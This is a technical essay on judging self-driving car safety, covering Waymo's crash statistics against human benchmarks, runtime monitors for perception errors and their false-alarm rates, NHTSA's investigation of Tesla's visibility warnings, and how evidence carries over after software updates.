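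Waymo relies on outcomes less than its publicity might suggest. It uses a safety case to decide whether a software release is safe enough, then checks that decision afterwards against crash data. It also cites a RAND study which found that releasing a slightly safer system early could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents the objection that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. The objection is especially awkward for judging vehicles by their driving record, because that record exists only after the public has taken the risk.

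### How many miles without a death?

Suppose human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is at the low end of the US range since 2014, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at about 1.1 to 1.4. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate *r*, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, its record must be so good that a fleet with the human rate would match it by luck only 5% of the time:

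e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = ln 20 / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, on average. If the fleet causes one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two deaths it rises to 578 million. Proving that a fleet is better takes far more miles if the improvement is modest. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need about 6 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that it is safer at all.

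By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance in the first calculation. But that calculation requires a record with no deaths, and the national death rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's published comparison covers only city surface streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths and reports them together with serious injuries. Philip Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that such a conclusion would take a billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, so a fleet would need five or fewer to demonstrate a lower rate. A billion miles is enough to detect a halving of deaths, but probably not a one-fifth reduction.

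### Evidence from less serious crashes

Less serious crashes are more frequent, so they give useful evidence much earlier. The table applies the same formula to Waymo's human benchmarks for the cities where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one to show "no worse" |
|---|---|---|
| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
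| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

No real fleet avoids every injury for long, so researchers compare the number of crashes with the number expected from human drivers. The larger the difference, the fewer miles they need to detect it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concludes that 6.1 million miles with trained operators are enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the two lowest severity classes, S0 and S1.

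A vehicle's record of minor crashes is a good guide to its risk of fatal ones only if the two have similar causes. A cautious car could avoid hundreds of minor collisions and still fail to detect a person lying in the road. Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the finding as wrong. Serious crashes are so rare that one or two can change such a comparison.

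### Waymo's crash rates

The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries than human drivers. In crashes between vehicles at intersections, the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of airbag deployments was 91% lower (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

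Waymo's own figures up to June 2026, calculated with the same methods, show 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The injury crashes break down as follows.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
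| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts include every crash regardless of fault, which may explain the small reduction in front-to-rear crashes, since careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. Nearly half of the overall reduction comes from intersections, where obeying signals and speed limits could help as much as good perception. The pedestrian figures are probably more informative about perception, but we can't use them to separate its effect from that of cautious driving.

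The published figures imply that the 95% reduction in the most serious crashes is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is exact, chance alone gives an interval of roughly 85% to 99%. The interval for all injury crashes is narrower, roughly 79% to 85%, because that reduction is based on about 183 events. The count of serious crashes may rise, because Waymo confirms them from police reports and leaves out cases whose reports haven't arrived. Two more would lower the reduction to 91%, which is still very large.

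All these totals combine miles driven on many software releases, and there is a separate dispute over whether miles on an old release count as evidence about a new one.

### How fair is the human benchmark?

Until a federal rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents as crashes, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The damage thresholds are now closer, but companies are still more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies. Of Waymo's reported crashes that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

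It also matters whether researchers count crashes or vehicles. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so the human rate must count vehicles too. For every million miles driven in the US in 2022, there were about 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles, and comparing a robotaxi fleet with that figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

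Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers in cars of every age. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Nobody has comparable mileage for sober, attentive drivers, so the record can be used to judge whether Waymo improves on current traffic, but not whether its cars drive as well as a competent and careful human.

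The most substantial outside check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which examined reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the researchers had 736 crashes. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75% that accounts for chance alone. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result.

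The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, which doesn't contradict the 35% because it concerns injury crashes over a longer period, but the size of the reported reduction depends heavily on which crashes are counted. The study isn't fully independent, since it used Waymo's mileage data and the companies' own crash reports. IIHS concludes that driverless cars are safer "on a limited scale" and that the federal data are too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion.

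Other critics doubt how far the results apply elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Crash rates also don't capture some harms, such as when stalled robotaxis delayed emergency crews during the San Francisco power cut.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

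A comparable crash rate requires crash reports, driverless mileage and a human benchmark for the same roads. US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the result as the lack of a common yardstick for safety claims.

Federal data contain many Tesla crash reports, but most concern Level 2 driver assistance, in which a person must supervise the car. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes most Level 2 reports to Tesla and explains this mainly by the size of its fleet. Even with mileage data, a Level 2 crash rate would measure the car and its driver together. It would miss software mistakes that drivers corrected by braking in time, so it wouldn't be comparable to the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars.

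The US reporting order doesn't cover driving in China, so its data can't be used to calculate a crash rate for robotaxis run there by Baidu or other operators. A fair comparison would need crash and mileage data from Chinese cities and a benchmark for local drivers. Waymo's results can't substitute for that data, because they describe Waymo's cars and procedures. Even within San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher driverless crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, though neither company's data covered much more than a million miles.

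Researchers can partly make up for missing mileage data by studying the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix for each company in the federal data with that of human drivers. If intersection crashes fall more than crashes overall, their share of the total falls. But a small share could also mean that a fleet has many crashes of other types, so the method can't show which fleet is safer.

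### Leading indicators

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, because they record harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses and risky driving, record what tends to precede that harm. In October 2026 the European Commission presented on both to the UN group working on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the research behind the presentation used SHRP2, a large US study of ordinary people's driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

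The research tested distance headway, which is the gap to the vehicle in front, and time to collision, which is that gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling 5 metres behind a lorry at the same speed has a dangerously short headway, but its time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing.

The researchers judged each measure by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of crashes that the measure would flag against the share of normal driving that it would flag by mistake, at every possible warning threshold. The area is the probability that the measure rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. Headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

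These scores are good for following trends in a fleet but poor for predicting individual crashes. An AUC of about 0.88 is compatible with a threshold that flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If there are 100,000 normal stretches for every crash, that threshold produces about 20,000 false warnings per crash. A manufacturer could still learn a lot from seeing its cars begin to follow others more closely after a change.

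The value of the scores also depends on how early the measure separates the two groups, because almost any car has a short headway just before it hits the one in front. The scores come from human drivers, and an automated car may crash for different reasons.

Learned perception adds a more serious problem, because an automated car usually calculates headway from its own perception. In the RSS example where perception missed the lead car, the log would show ample headway right up to the collision. Near misses with objects that the car never detected may not appear in the record unless somebody reviews the raw sensor data. The Commission presents the indicators as support for safety cases and in-service monitoring, a more modest role than replacing other evidence.

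### Attacks that have not happened yet

The 275-million-mile calculation assumes that future miles resemble past ones and that each mile is an independent trial. Neither assumption holds for an attack. A flaw like the one in the Jeep can be present in every car for years without affecting the crash rate until someone exploits it.

Miles are also the wrong unit when one exploit can affect a whole fleet at once. Years of operation are a better unit, but no company has many years of data. Even if fleet-wide attacks came at random and at a constant rate, six years without one would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than once every two years on average. In practice the rate varies, because a larger fleet is a more attractive target and a newly published weakness can prompt many attempts.

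A clean driving record also doesn't limit how much harm an attack could do. If an attacker took control of all of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars one evening and caused a serious crash with one in 50, there would be 60 serious crashes, more than the 55 Waymo calculates it has avoided over its entire history. The one-in-50 rate is invented, and taking over a whole fleet may be very hard, but the driving record can't be used to estimate how hard.

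Supporters of the driving record can reply that it doesn't have to cover attacks. A company could use crash rates as evidence about ordinary driving and hire specialists to attack its cars, much as researchers attacked the Jeep. The specialists could report how far they got, how many vehicles the same method would reach and how long the company took to fix the weakness. This would be much better evidence about attacks than any number of miles driven without one, although an attacker with a year to try might still break in after a team had failed within a month.

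The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it concedes part of the original view.

Specialists have to examine the car's software and connections to find a flaw before anyone exploits it. Judging the car by its driving record was supposed to let the public ignore those internals.

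## Whether a vehicle can detect that its perception is wrong

In the RSS example, nothing in the car detected that perception had missed the lead car, and crash statistics would show such an error only after the impact. Independent checks can therefore support the safety argument only to the extent that they detect perception errors in time and don't raise so many false alarms that people switch them off. Runtime monitors perform these checks on a component while the car is driving and can trigger a warning or a fallback.

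### What a monitor should detect

A monitor can look for unusual inputs, wrong outputs or dangerous outputs. People often confuse these targets.

- An unusual input, which researchers call out-of-distribution, differs from the data on which the network was trained. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume is unusual, but the network may still detect them.
- A wrong output can follow a perfectly ordinary input, as when the network misses a pedestrian in a grey coat on a clear afternoon.
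- A dangerous output would make the car do something harmful. If the network mistakes a postbox for a litter bin, the output is wrong but harmless. A missed pedestrian 80 metres ahead may also do no harm if the car is slow and detects them a second later.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that detecting unusual inputs is a poor substitute for detecting wrong outputs. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. An ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside the scope and for none inside it. Two networks trained for the same task have different scopes, so their ideal monitors also differ.

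Researchers tested image classifiers on ordinary pictures mixed with unusual ones. The unusual pictures either showed objects that the network had never learned, were brightened, blurred or pixelated, or were adversarial. Since the researchers knew which pictures were unusual, they could simulate a perfect detector of unusual inputs. Even when the unusual pictures showed unknown objects, which the network is bound to get wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors occurred on ordinary pictures. It missed a larger share in tests with altered or adversarial pictures.

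One network in the study was right on 93.7% of ordinary pictures but only 55.2% of strongly brightened ones. With 10,000 pictures of each kind, the perfect detector would reject all the brightened ones and have this effect:

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, all accepted | 630 | 9,370 |
| Brightened pictures, all rejected | 4,480 | 5,520 |

It would catch 4,480 of 5,110 errors, or 88%, and throw away 5,520 correct answers. In a car, those 5,520 would be false alarms.

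Confusing unusual inputs with errors also affects which monitor a manufacturer would choose. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that the best at spotting unusual inputs was not always the best at spotting errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) has since applied the same distinction to a vision system for landing aircraft.

Neither target accounts for how dangerous an error is. Every error counts the same in the picture tests, but a car's monitor should give the most weight to errors that would change how the car drives. Curran and colleagues criticised attack research for rarely measuring whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous, and the same criticism applies to a monitor tested only on labelled pictures.

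### Seven detection methods

| Method | What it examines | Score | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | The network's own output | Probability of the top class | Confident errors and objects the network never reports |
| Ensemble | Outputs of several separately trained networks | How much they disagree | Errors that all of them share |
| Feature distance | Values inside the network | Distance from the values for training images | Errors on familiar-looking images |
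| Consistency over time | Successive outputs | Jumps in label, position or size | Steady errors and slow drift |
| Sensor agreement | Camera, radar and lidar detections | Share of detections without a match | Conditions or attacks that affect both sensors |
| Map check | Detected signs, kerbs and lanes | Share of mapped objects found | People and vehicles, which the map doesn't show |
| Intrusion detection | Messages on the vehicle's network | Departure from normal traffic | Deception outside the car, such as a sticker |

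#### Checks on the network itself

Confidence is the score that needs the least extra computation, because the network already calculates it. A classifier gives each class a raw score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes. Raw scores of 4 for a pedestrian, 2 for a cyclist and 1 for background make "pedestrian" 84% likely. Raw scores of 0, −2 and −3 also give 84%, although the evidence for every class is much weaker. The "energy" score is the logarithm of the sum, which is 4.2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Neither score helps much if the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, because the monitor then has no reported object to check.

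An ensemble runs several networks on the same image. If three detect a pedestrian and two don't, the disagreement is a useful warning, though running five networks takes roughly five times the computing power of running one. All five can still give the same wrong answer if their training data has the same gap.

Feature-distance monitors compare the values in one of the network's inner layers with the values that layer produced for the training images. One such monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws the tightest possible box around the training values and raises an alarm when a new image's values fall outside it. In the tests by Guérin and colleagues, a simple version caught 75% of errors on average, and 68% of its alarms were correct. Leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified tightened the boxes and raised the share of errors caught to 77%. SMIRK's safety cage also raised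 false alarms, rejecting correct detections of the construction worker.

The tests used small pictures of single objects, so the percentages don't apply to road scenes. They also overstate how well most of the monitors would work, because the researchers gave each one that needed an alarm threshold the value that worked best on the test data. A manufacturer has to set the threshold before the car meets the conditions the monitor is supposed to detect. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) is about how to choose that threshold.

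A related method trains a second network to compress and rebuild normal sensor data and raises an alarm when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Ranjbar and colleagues cite a lidar monitor of this type that needs only 98 kilobytes of memory and reached 90.2% accuracy on recorded driving data with artificial obstacles, compared with 85.1% for an earlier method. These accuracy figures don't separate missed anomalies from false alarms. A powerful network may also rebuild an anomaly so well that the monitor raises no alarm.

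#### Checks against other information

A monitor can also test whether successive outputs make physical sense. In Tempe, the software changed Elaine Herzberg's label from vehicle to other and back to vehicle within 1.4 seconds. A rule that raised an alarm after two changes in two seconds would have done so 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 84 metres away. How useful the rule would have been depends on how often harmless objects also changed labels, which a single crash can't show. The rule would not have helped if the software had consistently labelled her a parked vehicle. It would also miss the attack on shared perception that moved a car's reported position in small steps.

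Comparing sensors can reveal an object that one of them never detected, which confidence and consistency checks often can't do. Radar may report something solid 50 metres ahead where the camera's neural network reports an empty lane. The disagreement shows that one of the two is wrong, but not which. A cause that hides an object from both sensors also makes them agree, so the estimates of joint misses for two perception channels apply here too.

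A vehicle can detect poor perception before any pedestrian appears by comparing what its network finds with a map. If the map lists 20 signs and posts within view and the network finds only 8, the cameras may be dirty or the fog too thick. This check fails where the map is out of date, and a car that has miscalculated its own position may look for the signs in the wrong place.

#### Intrusion detection

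An intrusion detection system monitors messages between the vehicle's computers. A signature-based system looks for the patterns of known attacks. It can find these quickly and with few false alarms, but it misses new attacks. An anomaly-based system learns what normal traffic looks like and reports departures from it. Ranjbar and colleagues describe one called INDRA, which tries to reconstruct each sequence of messages. It detected more than 80% of many attack types with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A successor, TENET, missed 32.7% fewer attacks and used a much smaller model.

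A false-alarm rate below 1% can still be too high. If a system checks 50 sequences a second and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 180 false alarms an hour.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A camera system that processes ten frames a second checks 36,000 frames an hour. Researchers often compare monitors at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, so 5% of ordinary frames cause false alarms:

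36,000 × 0.05 = 1,800 false alarms an hour

To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, the monitor can wrongly flag only one frame in 36 million.

Errors are also much rarer on the road than in most tests, so each alarm is less likely to be correct. If perception is wrong in one frame in 10,000 and the monitor catches 75% of those frames, it raises about 2.7 correct alarms an hour alongside the 1,800 false ones.

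The usual remedy is to combine frames. The monitor might warn only after six alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would happen by chance in 0.05⁶ of frames. But false alarms often have a lasting cause, such as a wet windscreen, so the last column of the table assumes an 80% chance that a false alarm is followed by another in the next frame. Each frame that completes a run counts as one false alarm.

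| Alarms in a row | Delay after the first alarm | Distance at 100 km/h | False alarms if independent | False alarms if 80% repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 m | 1,800 an hour | 1,800 an hour |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 6 m | 4.5 an hour | about 1,150 an hour |
| 6 | 0.5 s | 14 m | one in 1,800 hours | about 590 an hour |
| 66 | 6.5 s | 181 m | practically none | one in 1,100 hours |

Waiting half a second is enough if the false alarms are independent. If they repeat, the car would have to wait 6.5 seconds, during which it would travel 181 metres.

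The delays in the table also assume that the monitor raises an alarm in every frame once perception has failed. If it catches each wrong frame with a probability of 75%, independently, it needs about 18 frames on average to produce six alarms in a row. A car at 100 km/h covers about 49 metres in that time. Requiring alarms in at least eight of the last ten frames works better, because it detects 53% of failures within the first ten frames, compared with 36% for six in a row. If false alarms in individual frames are independent, this rule is triggered by mistake only about once in 17,000 hours.

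How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the car does in response. Leaving a slightly longer gap to the car in front does little harm, so weak evidence can justify it, while stopping in a motorway lane needs stronger evidence. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation because it found little demonstrated hazard. This is some evidence that needless slowing can be less dangerous than it seems, at least when a driver can press the accelerator, but it would be a weak reason to accept hundreds of false alarms an hour.

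### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, so it can't compare their data with radar or lidar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added a "degradation detection system" through a software update. This system is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has made the cameras unreliable and warn the driver.

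NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By 18 March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

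Tesla began developing an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected only three of the nine incidents. In April 2025, Tesla claimed that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know which cars used this technique or when they had started using it.

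In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla for the figures that anyone would need to judge such a monitor:

- how often two versions of the detector were right and wrong, both when they raised an alarm and when they did not
- the alarm thresholds and any later changes to them
- the time from the first appearance of fog or glare to its detection, and from detection to the driver's alert
- what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms and needless braking

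The agency also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A monitor can detect glare correctly and still fail to protect anyone if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, reports that the engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have announced a recall for this problem by then.

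The nine crashes show that the detector can fail in ordinary conditions, but not how often, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it warned a driver correctly. The requested timings may be even more revealing than the counts. A driver who needs three seconds to respond at 100 km/h travels 83 metres before braking, and then another 55 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a warning that waits for the car ahead to appear comes too late, so the monitor has to detect the fog itself.

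### Why an attack can look like bad weather

A lidar can suddenly lose half its points because of heavy spray from a lorry or because somebody at the roadside is aiming a laser at it. A camera image can lose contrast because of fog, a dirty lens or a light aimed at the camera. The monitor measures the missing points or low contrast, which can result from either ordinary conditions or an attack.

Pavlitska and colleagues found this overlap when they combined hazard analysis with its security equivalent, threat analysis. Poor generalisation appears in the hazard analysis as a failure to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions, and in the threat analysis as an attacker putting an unfamiliar object in front of the car. The researchers rated this threat as high risk and listed detection of unusual inputs among the countermeasures. They also described an attacker using flickering lights to slow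 the perception software, causing a delay that could look like an ordinary computing delay.

The car should respond before it knows which explanation is right, because the first response is usually the same for both and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second. It can slow down, leave more room and rely more on whichever sensors still agree. Slowing from 100 to 70 km/h roughly halves the braking distance. If the problem continues, the car can begin its fallback manoeuvre.

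The cause of a perception error can still affect later steps. If the intrusion detection system has also raised an alarm, the car should treat remote instructions that arrive through the same network with caution. An attacker might also want the car to stop, and a design that halts as soon as it detects a possible error lets anyone with a bright light block a road. Responding in stages reduces that risk.

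Another weakness of detectors designed for attacks is that a high score against known attacks doesn't show that they will catch an attacker who has studied them to find what they overlook. For example, some lidar defences look for the "shadow" that a hidden object leaves in the data, and an attacker may try to cover the shadow too. Curran and colleagues note that researchers can rarely prove a defence secure. Bad weather doesn't adapt to a detector, so a test in fog remains informative for longer than a test against known attacks.

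### Finding the cause afterwards

The later investigation has to find the cause because each cause has a different remedy. Fog may call for more training data or a narrower operational design domain. A damaged camera needs replacing. An attack may recur and may require a security fix for every car with the same weakness.

Investigators need the raw sensor data from before and after the alarm, because a list of detected objects can't show what perception missed. They also need the monitor's scores, the network messages and the exact model version. If they have this data from a fleet, they can compare alarms across many cars.

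| Pattern of alarms | Explanation to check first |
|---|---|
| One car, in many places | Dirty, misaligned or damaged sensor |
| Many cars in one area, for a few hours | Fog, low sun or someone interfering from the roadside |
| Many cars at one spot, in all weather | Altered sign or changed road layout |
| Many cars with one software version, in many places | Fault in the update |
| Many cars in many places at the same moment | Failure of a shared service, or a remote attack |

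Grouping alarms by junction and day can make even an imperfect monitor useful. Suppose a fleet's cars drive through a junction 500 times a day and take 20 seconds each time, or about 2.8 hours in total. If the monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours, investigators would expect 0.0028 false alarms there a day. The chance of two or more on one day is about 4 in a million. Across 1,000 such junctions, chance alone would produce a pair roughly once every 260 days, so every pair is worth investigating. Low sun can also cause a pair, so investigators still need the weather record and the raw images.

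Fleet data can omit the most important cases. NHTSA reports that Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period because limits in its data and labelling prevented Tesla from identifying them uniformly. In a letter about Tesla's safety data, Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the car's data connection, so Tesla's automatic system receives nothing. Manufacturers could partly address this by treating an unexplained loss of contact as an alarm and by recovering the data stored in the car.

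### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment would have to measure what share of dangerous perception errors a monitor detects early enough for the car to respond, at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. An independent team could run the monitor in a large fleet without letting its alarms affect the driving. The manufacturer would fix the model version and the alarm thresholds before the first trip.

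The hardest part is finding the errors that the monitor misses. Software can find some of them afterwards. For example, if perception first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres, a later analysis can trace the pedestrian back through the recording and show that they were already visible at 60 metres. Extra sensors on some of the cars and human review of randomly chosen recordings would help to find objects that perception never detected. The team would then replay each error through the driving software to see whether it would have led to a collision or a dangerously short gap.

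The size of the experiment can be calculated in the same way as the mileage for deaths. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor raises no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the cars must drive about 3,000 hours without one. Showing with the same confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous errors requires it to catch 299 in a row. If such errors occur once every 1,000 hours on average, that takes about 299,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would cover this in ten days, although the team should spread the hours over a year to include every season.

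Rare conditions would need staged tests with dummies on a closed track. Attacks would need a separate test by specialists who know how the monitor works and can adapt to it. That test would measure the effort needed to evade the monitor, so its results would not belong in the same percentage as the other results.

A monitor shown to catch 99% of dangerous errors would be very useful, but it would not be enough on its own to show that the vehicle is safe. If the perception network made one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, the monitor would miss one every 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ an hour. That is 1,000 times the 10⁻⁸ target for ASIL D hardware, although some of the missed errors would hurt nobody. To reach 10⁻⁸, the monitor could miss only one dangerous error in 100,000, and the same fleet would need about 27 years to demonstrate this. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from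 a perception network that makes fewer dangerous errors.

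## Whether evidence survives a software update

A manufacturer usually improves perception in cars it has already sold by retraining the network and sending out the result as a software update. The manufacturer's existing test scores, monitor thresholds and crash rates describe the old network. How much of this evidence still applies depends on what changed and how much the manufacturer retests.

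A carmaker might find that its emergency braking system fails too often to detect pedestrians at night. If its engineers add night images to the training data and retrain the network, they have to decide whether the retrained network, version 5, should replace version 4.

### Impact assessment under UN Regulation 156

In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, the carmaker must work out what an update affects before sending it. The carmaker needs a software update management system (SUMS), a set of company processes that an authority audits. The certificate for these processes lasts at most three years, according to Glama's copy of the English text of *UN Regulation No. 156*. The processes must identify every software version uniquely, with a checksum or similar value that reveals any change to the file. They must also find the other systems that depend on the updated one. For version 5,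 the dependent systems would include path prediction, the braking decision and any runtime monitor.

*UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) requires the carmaker to assess whether earlier test results "no longer cover the vehicle after modification". This is the hard part for a neural network, and the regulation prescribes no method for it. For each update, the carmaker must record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the carmaker sought approval, and that the update passed verification and validation.

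If version 5 affects the approved characteristics of emergency braking, the carmaker must apply for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can proceed on its own assessment. The regulation uses an identifier called the RXSWIN to track approved software, with X standing for the number of another UN regulation. In an example from the testing company UL, the identifier for steering software starts with "RX79" because Regulation 79 covers steering. An inspector can use the RXSWIN to check whether a car's software matches its approval.

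A vehicle's software identification number (RXSWIN) has to change only when an update leads to a new or extended type approval, so two versions of a perception model could share the same number. Safety engineers therefore need to tie their evidence to the checksum of the exact model file.

ISO 24089, which VCA calls the closest standard to the regulation, covers the engineering of updates, including the company's organisation and servers, the update package and the delivery campaign. It doesn't limit how many pedestrians an updated perception model may miss.

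In the EU, Regulation 156 has applied to all new vehicle types since July 2024, but UN experts are still discussing updates to cars already on the road. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the experts' working group may propose a classification of updates. In September 2026, Japan asked whether manufacturers can make any updates that affect type approval under UN regulations that don't yet refer to the common provisions on software identification.

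### Better on average, worse in low sun

Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. Suppose the carmaker tests the old and new versions on 100,000 pedestrians, with different kinds of pedestrians in the proportions its cars normally meet.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed by version 4 | Missed by version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90,000 | 720 (0.8%) | 450 (0.5%) |
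| Night | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 135 (1.5%) |
| Low sun | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 250 (25%) |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 835 (0.84%) |

Version 5 misses 165 fewer pedestrians overall and is better at night, as intended, but in low sun it misses two and a half times as many as before. Adding night images can affect how the network handles glare, even though nobody changed the low-sun images.

A carmaker that judged releases only by the bottom row would accept version 5, but if it forbade any new miss, it would reject almost every retrained network, because two versions rarely miss exactly the same pedestrians. In practice, the carmaker has to choose a limit for each condition before it sees the results.

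### How many scenes the comparison needs

Suppose version 4 misses 1% of pedestrians in some condition, and the carmaker wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (a two-sided test), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of samples needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.015 − 0.01)² ≈ 7,700

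The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The samples must be independent, so ten frames of the same pedestrian count as little more than one sample.

If testers examine low sun separately, the same formula gives only about 100 pedestrians per version for the large regression in the table, from 10% to 25%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% in that condition would still take 7,700 per version. Since only one pedestrian in 100 appears in low sun, the cars would have to record about 770,000 pedestrians to collect that many. Carmakers can avoid this effort by keeping a library of difficult scenes from earlier drives.

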